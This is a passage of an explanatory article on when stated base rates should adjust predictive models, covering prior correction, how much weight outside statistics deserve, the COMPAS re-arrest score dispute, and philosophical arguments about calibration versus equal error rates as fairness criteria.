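# When stated population statistics should override observed data in predictions about people

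## What it means for a stated statistic to override data

Predictive models estimate unknown facts about people, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a defendant will be arrested again. They rely mostly on observed data, which consists of records of past cases and measurements of the person. Sometimes they also use a stated statistic, an aggregate fact about a population that someone asserts to the model or builds into it. This is usually a base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. Statisticians have established rules for combining a base rate with evidence about an individual, and psychologists have shown that people readily neglect the base rate when they have a description of the individual. The rules do not settle how far to trust a base rate that conflicts with the data, or whether it is fair to apply one to an individual.

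Suppose a hospital trained a model on records in which 20% of patients had a certain disease. From one patient's symptoms and test results, the model estimates a 30% chance of disease. The patient attends a clinic where, according to the health authority, 40% of patients have the disease. The 40% conflicts with the 20% in the training records, which is built into every score the model produces. It does not contradict the 30% estimate, since a patient with reassuring test results can have a below-average chance.

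### Three operations called "overriding"

Someone who wants the 40% to override the model could mean three things. Prior correction starts with a probability of 40% instead of 20%, then adjusts it using the patient's own evidence. Replacement discards the score and gives every patient at the clinic 0.40. Average matching shifts all the clinic's scores together until they average 40%. If the clinic's scores average 0.28 before adjustment, average matching by simple addition raises each one by 0.12. Three patients would then receive the following predictions.

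| Model's score | Prior correction | Replacement | Average matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 1.07 |

Replacing individual evidence with a stated statistic makes sense only when that evidence is uninformative. Here, doing so would give the same estimate for a patient who is almost certainly healthy and one who is almost certainly ill.

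The case for average matching is stronger, despite the impossible prediction of 1.07. In *Shift Happens*, Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) studied it for classifiers that move to a new setting where users know the overall rate but not why it changed. They proved that the right adjustment always lowers the total error if the rate is exactly that of the cases being scored. Adding a constant suits squared error, but other error measures need other adjustments, and the wrong pairing can increase the error. They also devised a version that keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. The guarantee covers only the total error, and some individual predictions move further from the truth.

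In 17,527 trials on shifted datasets, average matching did better on average than prior correction in nearly every comparison. The stated rates were either exact or off by up to eight percentage points, and prior correction sometimes raised the error even when the rate was exact. But three of the four kinds of shift the team created broke the assumption on which prior correction depends, so the results are a reason to check that assumption before using the method, not to abandon it.

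### The arithmetic of prior correction

Prior correction comes from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person has the outcome than if not. The patient's score of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.43, and the model's starting odds were 0.25, so the symptoms and test results have a likelihood ratio of about 1.71, which is mild evidence of disease. With a base rate of 40%, the starting odds are 0.67, and multiplying them by 1.71 gives odds of 1.14, or a probability of 0.53.

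The corrected figure should be higher than both the score and the stated rate, because the evidence raises the estimate above the base rate, which is now 40% rather than 20%. Averaging 0.30 and 0.40 would give the wrong answer.

Multiplying the odds of any score by the new starting odds over the old, here 0.67 / 0.25, or 2.67, gives the corrected odds without the likelihood ratio. Changing the base rate has little effect when the individual evidence is strong. A score of 0.95 has odds of 19, which become about 51, and the probability rises only to 0.98. The correction adds the same amount to everyone's log odds, so, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes, any error in the original score stays the same size in log odds but grows or shrinks as a probability. If the patient's score should have been 0.25 instead of 0.30, the five-point error becomes a six-point one after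 correction.

The effect on accuracy can be substantial. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) trained a neural network on artificial data split evenly between two classes, then tested it on sets with other proportions. When one class made up 10% of cases, correcting the network's outputs with the true rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. The correction made no difference when the test set was also evenly split.

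Sometimes the stated rate should entirely replace the rate in the data, because the latter is an artefact of how the sample was collected. Researchers who study rare outcomes often collect every case they can find and a similar number of non-cases, so about half their sample has the outcome by design. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) recommends this sampling method for the study of war. Of the 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries in its data, 1,042 were at war, or 0.34%. A model trained on all the wars and an equal number of peaceful pairs might score one pair at 0.90. Replacing the sample's 50% rate with 0.34%, which the paper calls prior correction, lowers that score to about 0.03.

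### When the stated rate is true and the correction is still wrong

The correction assumes that, among people with the same outcome, the evidence is distributed the same way in both populations. Symptoms and test results must have the same spread at the clinic as in the training records, both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. Only the proportion of patients who have the disease may differ.

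King and Zeng give an example of how this fails. A researcher compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The hospital patients not only have cancer but have also sought care, found a specialist and had the right tests. A model trained on these people therefore partly predicts who goes to the doctor, and adjusting the base rate doesn't correct that. A change of definition can cause a similar problem. If the clinic's rate is 40% because the health authority now counts mild cases, the typical person counted as having the disease no longer resembles those in the training records.

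In some cases, even an accurate rate should not change the score. Suppose 40% of the clinic's patients have the disease because they are older than the patients in the training records, and the model already uses age. A 70-year-old with given test results has the same chance of disease in both groups, so the patient's score of 0.30 is still right. Heiser and colleagues call this covariate shift: the mix of characteristics changes, while the probability of the outcome given those characteristics does not. With the same two rates, the score should be 0.53 if the disease has become more common among otherwise similar people, and 0.30 if the clinic only sees older ones. Whoever states the rate needs to explain why it differs from the rate in the training data, which people often fail to do.

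Double counting is a related error. If 40% of the patients in the training records already had the disease, the score of 0.30 reflects that rate, and multiplying its odds by 2.67 counts it twice. King and Zeng's formula rules this out in principle, because the correction falls to zero when the sample rate equals the population rate, but it is easy to compare the stated rate with the wrong sample rate. If 20% of all the training patients had the disease but 40% of those from this clinic did, and the model had each patient's clinic as an input, the overall 20% is the wrong baseline because the model has already learned the clinic's own rate. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, avoid the problem by correcting each group separately, from that group's rate in the training data to its rate in the new setting. A model that isn't given the clinic's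 name can still learn part of the difference from a postcode, and then even a careful correction counts some of it twice.

### How much weight a statement deserves

So far the 40% has been exact. Now suppose the clinic has counted 1,000 of its own patients and found the disease in 200 of them, or 20%, while the health authority still says 40%.

The standard way to combine a stated rate with observed data is to treat the statement as a certain number of earlier observations. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* represents a rate *p*, counted as *m* observations, by a beta distribution (the usual curve for uncertainty about a proportion) with parameters *mp* and *m*(1 − *p*). A statement of 40% counted as 100 observations is equivalent to 40 patients with the disease and 60 without. Adding the clinic's own count gives 240 out of 1,100, or about 22%.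 Using 22% as the base rate raises the patient's score only from 0.30 to 0.32.

If the statement is worth 1,000 observations, the combined rate is 30% and the patient's score becomes 0.42. If it is worth 10,000, the combined rate is 38%, and the clinic's own count hardly affects it. These results differ only because of *m*, the number of observations the statement is worth, which the formula does not supply. Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues (2026) call *m* the effective sample size in *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*.

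The number of people behind the statistic is only an upper limit on *m*. A survey of 10,000 people in another country, ten years ago, should count as fewer than 10,000 observations of this clinic's patients. Drug regulators face the same problem when a company wants to support a small trial with outside results. In draft guidance in 2026, the US regulator, the FDA, listed factors to consider, including the quality of the data, how recent they are, whether the outside study covered a similar population and measured the outcome in the same way, whether treatment has changed since, and how the study was designed. The FDA warns in particular that if adult results enter a children's trial at full weight, they will often outweigh whatever the trial finds, and may meet its criteria for success before it has enrolled anyone. It usually suggests keeping the adult estimate as the starting point but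 attaching much more uncertainty to it.

One way to give an outside sample less weight is to multiply its size by a fixed discount. At a discount of 0.1, a survey of 1,000 people counts as 100 observations. Choosing the discount takes judgement. Weru and colleagues describe a trial of HIV treatment in children whose investigators asked 13 experienced paediatricians to set it. Of the trials in the review that used a fixed discount, only a third explained where it came from. Of the 23 trials that used outside data, only seven reported checking that the patients had similar characteristics.

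Alternatively, the size of the disagreement between the statistic and the data can help set the weight. An analyst might start with even odds that the 40%, worth 100 observations, either applies to this clinic or has no bearing on it. After 200 cases in 1,000 patients, the probability that it applies falls to about one in a thousand, and the estimate is 20.1%. This seems sensible for a statistic of doubtful relevance, but it assumes that the 1,000 patients are a fair sample. If the clinic had selected them for a study with one case for every four non-cases, their 20% would carry no information about the base rate, and the analyst would have discarded the 40% when it was the better estimate.

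### Closer evidence and narrower groups

Individual evidence can make a group rate redundant. If all we know about a visitor is their sex, the share of men or women taller than 180 cm is the best available guide to whether they will have to stoop under a beam 180 cm from the floor. Once someone has measured the visitor at 172 cm, their sex makes no further difference to the prediction. Philosophers and statisticians call this screening off. It differs from the case of the patient at 0.95, whose odds still rose by the full factor of 2.67 even though the probability barely moved. Screening off depends on a good measurement. If the visitor's height is a rough guess from across the street, the group average becomes useful again, and the best estimate lies part of the way from the guess towards that average, an adjustment known as shrinkage.

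The other difficulty, known as the reference class problem, is choosing which group's statistics to use. In 1876 the logician John Venn asked about the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs both to the group of Englishmen aged fifty and to the group of consumptives, whose survival rate is much lower. Narrowing the group to people who share more of Smith's relevant characteristics makes it a closer match but leaves fewer recorded cases, until Smith is the only member.

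In the clinic example, the model's 0.30 is also an estimated rate for a group, in this case people with the same recorded symptoms and test results as the patient. The health authority's 40% is the rate for everyone at the clinic, regardless of symptoms. Since both numbers describe groups, it is misleading to call one "individual" and the other "statistical". It is more useful to compare how closely each group resembles the patient and how well its rate has been measured.

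### What to believe and what to do

Whether to treat the patient also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that missing the disease would be four times as harmful as treating a healthy person. Treatment is then worthwhile at any probability above 0.20, so the patient should get it whether the right figure is 0.30 or 0.53. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.50, and the decision depends on the clinic's base rate. The FDA also separates estimating a probability from deciding what to do about it. A trial may show a 98% probability that a drug works, but whether the remaining 2% is small enough can depend on how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist.

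Asiaee and Aryan also separate these steps in their algorithm. It first corrects the probabilities for each group's new base rate, then picks a cut-off for each group so that all groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. In a test on artificial data, choosing the cut-offs without correcting the probabilities reduced the gap between groups from 0.106 to 0.023, and adding the correction reduced it only to 0.020, so almost all of the reduction came from the cut-offs. Equalizing the rates of positive decisions also moved the groups' error rates further apart, and estimating the probabilities better would not show whether that trade-off was worthwhile.

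A patient mostly benefits from being treated because of a clinic's base rate. A defendant who stays in jail because of a group's base rate might accept the arithmetic and still object to its use, and more data would not resolve that objection.

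## Re-arrest scores: how base rates set calibration against equal error rates

Many American courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. One of the best known is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, developed by a company then called Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and the software converts the answers into scores from 1 to 10. One score is for the risk of recidivism, or committing another crime.

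A dispute over whether COMPAS is biased against black defendants began in 2016 with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. Its main comparison covers 7,214 people. Following Northpointe's guide, the journalists defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years. They excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of re-arrest. Such a score is called a flag below.

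| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the two error rates. Black defendants who were not re-arrested were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been flagged, and white defendants who were re-arrested were much more likely than their Black counterparts not to have been flagged. The choice of cut-off did not explain this, since the false positive rates were still 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants when the journalists counted only scores of 8 or more as flags.

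Northpointe replied that a flag meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked this against ProPublica's data and found it was roughly true, as the last row of the table suggests. Black defendants had slightly more new arrests than white defendants in each of the three risk bands, so if the scores were wrong about black defendants as a group, they were a little too low.

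ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to be flagged than white defendants of the same age and sex, with similar criminal records and the same outcome over the next two years. Because this compares people with the same outcome, it is a more detailed version of the error-rate comparison rather than separate evidence of bias, and different base rates can produce the gap in the same way.

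### Calibration, predictive value and equalized odds

A score is calibrated if it matches the outcome rate in each group, so that about 30% of people given a score of 30% have the outcome. *Fairness and Fallacy*, a tutorial on base rates, gives an example of a score that fails this test. An algorithm assigns a 30% risk to 100 women and 100 men, and 20 of the women and 40 of the men later commit another crime. The score was too high for the women and too low for the men. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so Chouldechova tests only whether people with the same score have the same re-arrest rate in both groups.

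Positive predictive value is the share of people flagged by a model who have the outcome. It depends on the cut-off, and it can differ between groups even when the score is calibrated. A COMPAS flag covers every score from 5 to 10. If 9s and 10s make up a larger share of one group's flags, a larger share of its flagged members will be re-arrested, even when people with the same score are re-arrested at the same rate in both groups.

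Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. The true positive rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the model had flagged, or 100% minus the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the model had flagged. Predictive value, by contrast, is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest.

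### How base rates force the error rates apart

Chouldechova showed that these quantities are tied together by simple arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number with a new arrest is *Np*, and the model flags all of them except those it misses, which gives *Np* × (1 − miss rate) true positives. The predictive value then fixes the number of false positives. If it is 0.6, there are four false positives for every six true ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for each true one, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the false positives by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who had no new arrest gives:

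false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a score has a predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people have a new arrest. The score flags 300 of them, along with 200 of the 500 people who have no new arrest, for a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group the base rate is 30%. The score flags 180 of the 300 people with a new arrest and 120 of the other 700, for a false positive rate of 17%. The rate is higher in the first group because, at the same predictive value, more true positives mean more false positives, and because fewer people in that group have no new arrest.

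This can happen without anyone intending it or knowing a defendant's race. But the formula doesn't require a gap as large as the one in Broward County. With equal predictive values and equal miss rates, the county's base rates would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. Among defendants who had a new arrest, the score flagged a larger share of black defendants than white defendants, which widened the gap. Its slightly higher predictive value for black defendants narrowed it.

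Chouldechova calculated that if a flag had the same predictive value for black defendants as for white defendants, 0.59, and the two groups had the same false positive rate, the miss rate for black defendants would have to rise from 28% to about 70%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. Even a small difference in predictive value allows a much wider range of error rates.

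The error rates matter when a flag leads to harsher treatment. Suppose judges gave every flagged defendant a sentence one year longer than everyone else's. Among people who would have no new arrest, the average sentence would be about two and a half months longer for black defendants than for white defendants, which is one year multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Chouldechova also found the gap among defendants with few earlier offences and among those charged only with misdemeanours. The odds of a false flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

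### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova's general result is that if two groups have different base rates and equal predictive values, their false positive rates and miss rates cannot both be equal. The formula allows an exception when the predictive value is 100%, which no re-arrest score comes close to reaching. In that case, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the miss rates can be equal too.

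Her result concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score among people who have the outcome is the same in both groups, and so is the average among people who do not. The last two are a version of equalized odds for scores without a cut-off. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

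The proof is short. In a calibrated score, the scores in any group add up to the number of people who have the outcome, because 100 people with a score of 0.30 contribute 30 to the total and 30 of them have the outcome. Now take the groups of 1,000 with base rates of 50% and 30%. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it, the same in both groups. Then:

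500*x* + 500*y* = 500

700*x* + 300*y* = 300

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and other solutions would exist. For example, everyone could receive the base rate as their score, which would satisfy all three conditions but wouldn't help a judge distinguish one person from another.

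Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer. It doesn't rule out equalized odds alone. A model can have equal error rates in groups with different base rates if its designers give up calibration or make the calibrated scores less detailed.

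### Calibrated scores with equal error rates at one threshold

The theorems apply each pair of conditions to the same output, either the score or the flag. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) instead required the score to be calibrated and the flags to have equal error rates, with a judge applying the same threshold to everyone. They proved that both requirements can sometimes be met, even when base rates differ.

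Suppose the evidence is good enough to flag people in each of the two groups of 1,000 with a false positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 40%. Each person's score is then the re-arrest rate among people in their own group with the same flag status.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 100 | 140 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 200 | 120 |
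| Not flagged, no new arrest | 400 | 560 |
| Score of flagged people | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Score of everyone else | 0.33 | 0.18 |

All four scores are calibrated. A judge who detains everyone above 0.50 will detain exactly the flagged people, so the error rates are equal in the two groups. This contradicts neither theorem, because the predictive values now differ (75% and 56%), as do the average scores of people with no new arrest (0.42 in the first group and 0.25 in the second).

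The method works only if, in each group, the re-arrest rate is at or above the threshold among flagged people and below it among everyone else. A judge with a threshold of 0.60 would release everyone in the second group, and the error rates would no longer match. Better evidence helps because it lets a model separate people more accurately, which makes more combinations of error rates possible.

Pulling scores together loses information. In the example, a defendant with a 55% chance of re-arrest and one with a 95% chance could both receive a score of 0.75. Reich and Vijaykumar designed an algorithm that keeps as much detail as it can, but it still pulls scores together and assigns some of them partly at random, so two people with identical records can receive different scores. When they applied it to the COMPAS scores from Broward County, the algorithm removed the difference in error rates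 between black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated.

They measured the effect on losses in another application, which predicted whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and bills. They equalized only the true positive rates between people with more and less education. The lender's losses, on an index that counts a bad loan as ten times worse than a missed good one, rose from 0.517 to 0.532. Keeping the scores calibrated as well did not raise losses further. Dropping sensitive information from the model, a common way of trying to make it fair, raised them much more, to 0.591. These figures suggest that the increase can be small, but the lender had over 1,800 facts about each person, and the increase may be larger for a court with a short questionnaire.

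### When a group's base rate changes

So far the base rates have come from the same records as the error rates. Now suppose a state agency announces that a group's re-arrest rate has changed. Asiaee and Aryan's method corrects each group's scores separately, but they also worked out what happens to an uncorrected model. For each group, they make the assumption behind prior correction, that the base rate changes but the evidence among people with the same outcome does not.

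Under that assumption, the model's error rates stay the same. The false positive rate, for example, depends only on what the evidence looks like among people without the outcome, which hasn't changed. Predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, does change because it also depends on the base rate. So a model that satisfied equalized odds before the change still does, but if its flags were equally reliable in both groups, they usually no longer are.

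*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with invented parole data. Half of the women fail on parole, and the model is wrong about 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. Among the men, twice as many fail and the same number succeed, and the model's error rates are still 40%. But 25% of its predictions of failure and 57% of its predictions of success are wrong for men, while both figures are 40% for women. When error rates are equal, a higher base rate of failure makes predictions of failure more reliable and predictions of success less reliable.

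The same arithmetic applies to police officers who judge whether a driver has taken drugs. *Fairness and Fallacy* discusses a study in which blood tests found drugs in about 94% of the suspects whom specially trained officers had accused and who gave blood. But other officers had already arrested everyone the specialists examined, usually for failing a sobriety test, and the tutorial estimates that 86% of this whole group had taken drugs. In such a group, if officers caught 99% of impaired drivers and wrongly accused 40% of the others, about 94% of their accusations would be correct. Among drivers stopped only for erratic driving, half of whom might be impaired, about 71% of the same officers' accusations would be correct.

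Correcting the scores to the new base rate restores calibration, but it can also change the error rates. Suppose 250 of 1,000 people have a new arrest. A calibrated model gives 600 people a score of 0.10, 250 a score of 0.40 and 150 a score of 0.60, and a judge detains anyone above 0.50. Then the base rate rises from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. If the evidence behaves as Asiaee and Aryan assume, prior correction changes the three scores to 0.18, 0.57 and 0.75, so the judge now detains the middle group as well.

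| | 25%, original scores | 40%, original scores | 40%, corrected scores | Still 25%, scores corrected to 40% by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| False positive rate | 8% | 8% | 28% | 28% |
| Miss rate | 64% | 64% | 24% | 24% |
| Predictive value | 60% | 75% | 64% | 48% |

If a second group started with the same error rates and its base rate did not change, the correction would make the two groups' error rates unequal. A judge could make them equal again by raising the threshold for the first group to 0.60, since the correction leaves everyone in the same order. The judge would then release people in the first group at a level of risk that would lead to detention in the second. Berk and colleagues meet this conflict when they adjust their model for men so that its predictions of success are as reliable as those for women. The men's miss rate falls to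 20%, while the women's remains 40%. Their example also leaves the men's false positive rate at 40%, which is optimistic, because lowering the threshold on a given set of scores usually raises the false positive rate.

The last column of the table shows the danger of trusting an announced base rate too readily. The correction changes the error rates by the same amount whether or not that rate is true. If the rate is false, more people are detained without a new arrest to justify it, and the scores also lose their calibration.

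### Whether the announced change is real

Asiaee and Aryan's experiments support their formulas. On artificial data, the gap between two groups' error rates stayed at about three percentage points however far the base rates moved, and predictive values changed in line with the formulas. They also used the COMPAS data, but they created the changes in base rate themselves and kept the evidence stable. Their tests therefore cannot show whether real changes in re-arrest rates have the same effects.

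The assumption may be reasonable if re-arrests rise because people with the usual risk factors commit more crimes. It is less so if they rise because the police start making arrests for minor offences, since the newly arrested people may be older or have shorter records than those arrested before. Many scores also use earlier arrests as evidence, so a change in policing can alter the evidence and the outcome together.

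Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, use the COMPAS data as a real example of changing base rates. They report that 33% of white defendants and 49% of black defendants assessed in 2013 reoffended, compared with 64% and 71% of those assessed in 2014. Re-arrests among white defendants are unlikely to have nearly doubled in a year, and the increase may be an artifact of how ProPublica collected the data. Its court records end on 1 April 2016, so someone assessed in October 2014 could have a new arrest by then but could not yet have gone two years without one. If ProPublica removed people who lacked two years of follow-up but kept those who already had a new arrest, the rate for 2014 would be much too high.

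Someone who trusted the 2014 figures and corrected a model built on the 2013 data to match them would raise a white defendant's score from 0.30 to 0.61. The same problem would also inflate the predictive values and the base rates of 51% and 39% in ProPublica's main comparison. The false positive and miss rates should be less affected because, as Asiaee and Aryan explain, adding people with a new arrest doesn't change those rates much if the added people resemble the others who have one. ProPublica's central finding is therefore more reliable than the base rates its critics use to explain it, although the 2013 figures, which follow everyone for two full years, still show a large difference between the groups.

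### Re-arrest as a measure of re-offending

Even a perfectly counted re-arrest rate measures only arrests, while judges usually want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime. Chouldechova points out that many offenders are never identified. According to FBI statistics for 2015, police cleared, or solved, 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had therefore probably reoffended without being caught. An arrest also doesn't prove guilt, so some of those counted as true positives had probably not reoffended.

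If the police caught the same share of re-offenders in every group, arrest rates would understate re-offending, but the ratio between groups would be right. Unequal detection is more serious because it distorts the ratio too. If half the people in each of two groups commit another crime, and the police arrest 80% of the re-offenders in one group and 50% in the other, the re-arrest rates are 40% and 25%. Both rates are accurate, and correcting a model to match them would improve its predictions of arrest. But if the corrected scores were used to predict crime, they would wrongly treat the first group as more dangerous. Tests of calibration and equalized odds that use arrest records would not reveal this error.

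Unequal policing could explain the whole difference in re-arrest rates in Broward County if the police caught black re-offenders about 1.3 times as often as white re-offenders. That figure uses the rates in ProPublica's data, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and leaves aside wrongful arrests. With the 2013 rates, it is 1.5. Neither ratio seems impossible, given how many crimes go unsolved, but that doesn't show that detection was so unequal.

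ProPublica cites a 2013 study by the Canadian developers of another risk score, the Level of Service Inventory. They noticed that racial disparities appeared more consistently in the United States than in Canada, and suggested that bias in the justice system might be distorting the measurement of recidivism. Berk and colleagues add that a criminal record can carry earlier unjust treatment into a new score. These are reasons to expect a gap between arrests and offending, but they don't show how large it is.

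The evidence on the other side is also indirect. If the difference in re-arrest rates came mainly from selective enforcement against minor offences, it should shrink for violent crimes, which the police solve more than twice as often as property crimes. It doesn't shrink in ProPublica's data, where about 14% of black defendants and 9% of white defendants were re-arrested for a violent offence, a ratio of 1.5. This counts against minor arrests explaining the whole difference, although the police leave more than half of violent crimes unsolved and may not solve the rest evenly across groups. ProPublica also describes a study of 34,000 federal offenders by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who found higher average risk scores among black offenders and concluded that bias was not the cause. But checking a score against official records can only show that it predicts those records equally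 well for both groups, so a biased score can pass the check if the records are biased too.

To separate the effects of policing from those of conduct, researchers would need a measure of offending in each group that does not depend on the police, such as reports from victims or from offenders themselves. Without one, a stated re-arrest rate can justify changing a prediction of arrest, but changing a prediction of crime also requires an assumption about how often the police catch people in each group.

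## Re-arrest scores: which criterion fairness requires

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect re-arrest score cannot be calibrated and also satisfy equalized odds. If fairness required both, every such score would be unfair. Several philosophers have responded by rejecting one or the other as a requirement of fairness. They argue mainly from small invented cases in which it seems obvious whether anyone is treated unfairly.

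### A fair predictor that fails almost every test

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines giving people weighted coins at random, each labeled with its true chance of landing heads. He then assigns each person at random to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method could do as well, and the room plays no part in the prediction.

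Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score, coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

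Hedden argues that the predictor is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms, and that a condition a perfectly fair predictor can violate is not necessary for fairness. It follows that fairness does not require equal false positive rates, equal miss rates or equal predictive values. Hedden tests eleven criteria, and the predictor can violate all of them except calibration. Both rooms have the same base rate, so unequal base rates can't explain these violations. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50-50.

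One counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary, so the argument works if the first premise is true. But it doesn't show that calibration is necessary. To support that claim, Hedden argues separately that if a score of 0.6 indicated different chances in different groups, using it would seem to treat people differently because of their group. The case also doesn't single out calibration. The average score is 0.5 in both rooms, so the predictor also satisfies base-rate tracking, which was not among the eleven.

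A defender of equal error rates could also reply that rooms are the wrong kind of group. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, apply fairness criteria only to socially significant groups, such as sexes or ethnic groups, and not to groups such as people with even house numbers. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, affects how people behave and what their records contain, and that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. The defender still has to explain why unequal error rates, which wrong nobody in the rooms, are wrong in themselves for socially significant groups and not just a sign of some other wrong.

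### Whether a false positive rate gives anyone a complaint

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, considers the person who suffers the mistake. A teacher grades essays from two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 essays deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So in Section 1, two of the 20 students who deserved an A get a B (10%), while in Section 2, four of the 10 do (40%).

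Filbert, one of the four, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies with an argument in three steps:

1. A higher false positive rate gives Filbert no reason to wish he had been in the other section.
2. If an inequality gives members of a group no reason to prefer another group, they cannot complain of unfair procedure because of it.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the inequality does not make the procedure unfair.

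To support the first step, Long points out that a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section. If the teacher graded Section 1 slightly more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which three were wrong, a B there would have a 25% chance of being wrong. Section 1's false positive rate would still be only 15%, compared with 40% in Section 2, yet Filbert would now be better off in Section 2.

Whether the first step holds depends on what stays the same when Filbert changes sections. If he hands in the same essay to the same teacher, he gets the same grade. If all that stays the same is that his essay deserves an A, he would rather be in Section 1, where 90% of such essays got one. A teacher who ignores the section can produce the two sections' false positive rates only if the deserving essays in Section 2 look weaker. That might be chance in a classroom, but the equivalent in court is that people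 in one group who will not reoffend have longer records than such people in the other, perhaps because the police arrest them more readily. A black defendant could then reasonably think that a white person who had behaved identically would have a lower score.

Long could answer that this complaint is about policing, not the false positive rate, and that it would remain if a court equalized the rates another way. That seems right, but the false positive rate is still useful as a warning because, as Long accepts, unequal rates can point to underlying unfairness. Long also accepts that a community may suffer cumulative harm when courts needlessly detain many of its members.

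Long's other argument, which doesn't depend on imagining anyone in a different group, considers a different use of the score. With a calibrated score, equal false positive rates require a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate, whatever the decision is. Suppose a court used COMPAS to give cash grants to people at high risk of re-arrest. Equalizing the false positive rates would then deny grants to some black defendants while white defendants at the same risk received them. It is hard to see how that would be fairer. If equal false positive rates seem fair only when being flagged as high risk leads to jail, the harm of jail explains why they seem fair.

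### The same argument turned on calibration

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, uses Long's reasoning against calibration. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. 180 of the men are qualified, but only 20 of the women are, because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience. The hiring committee ignores sex. It approves 90% of qualified applicants and rejects 90% of unqualified ones, so its error rates are the same for men and women. But 84% of the men it approves are qualified (162 of 194), compared with 27% of the women (18 of 66).

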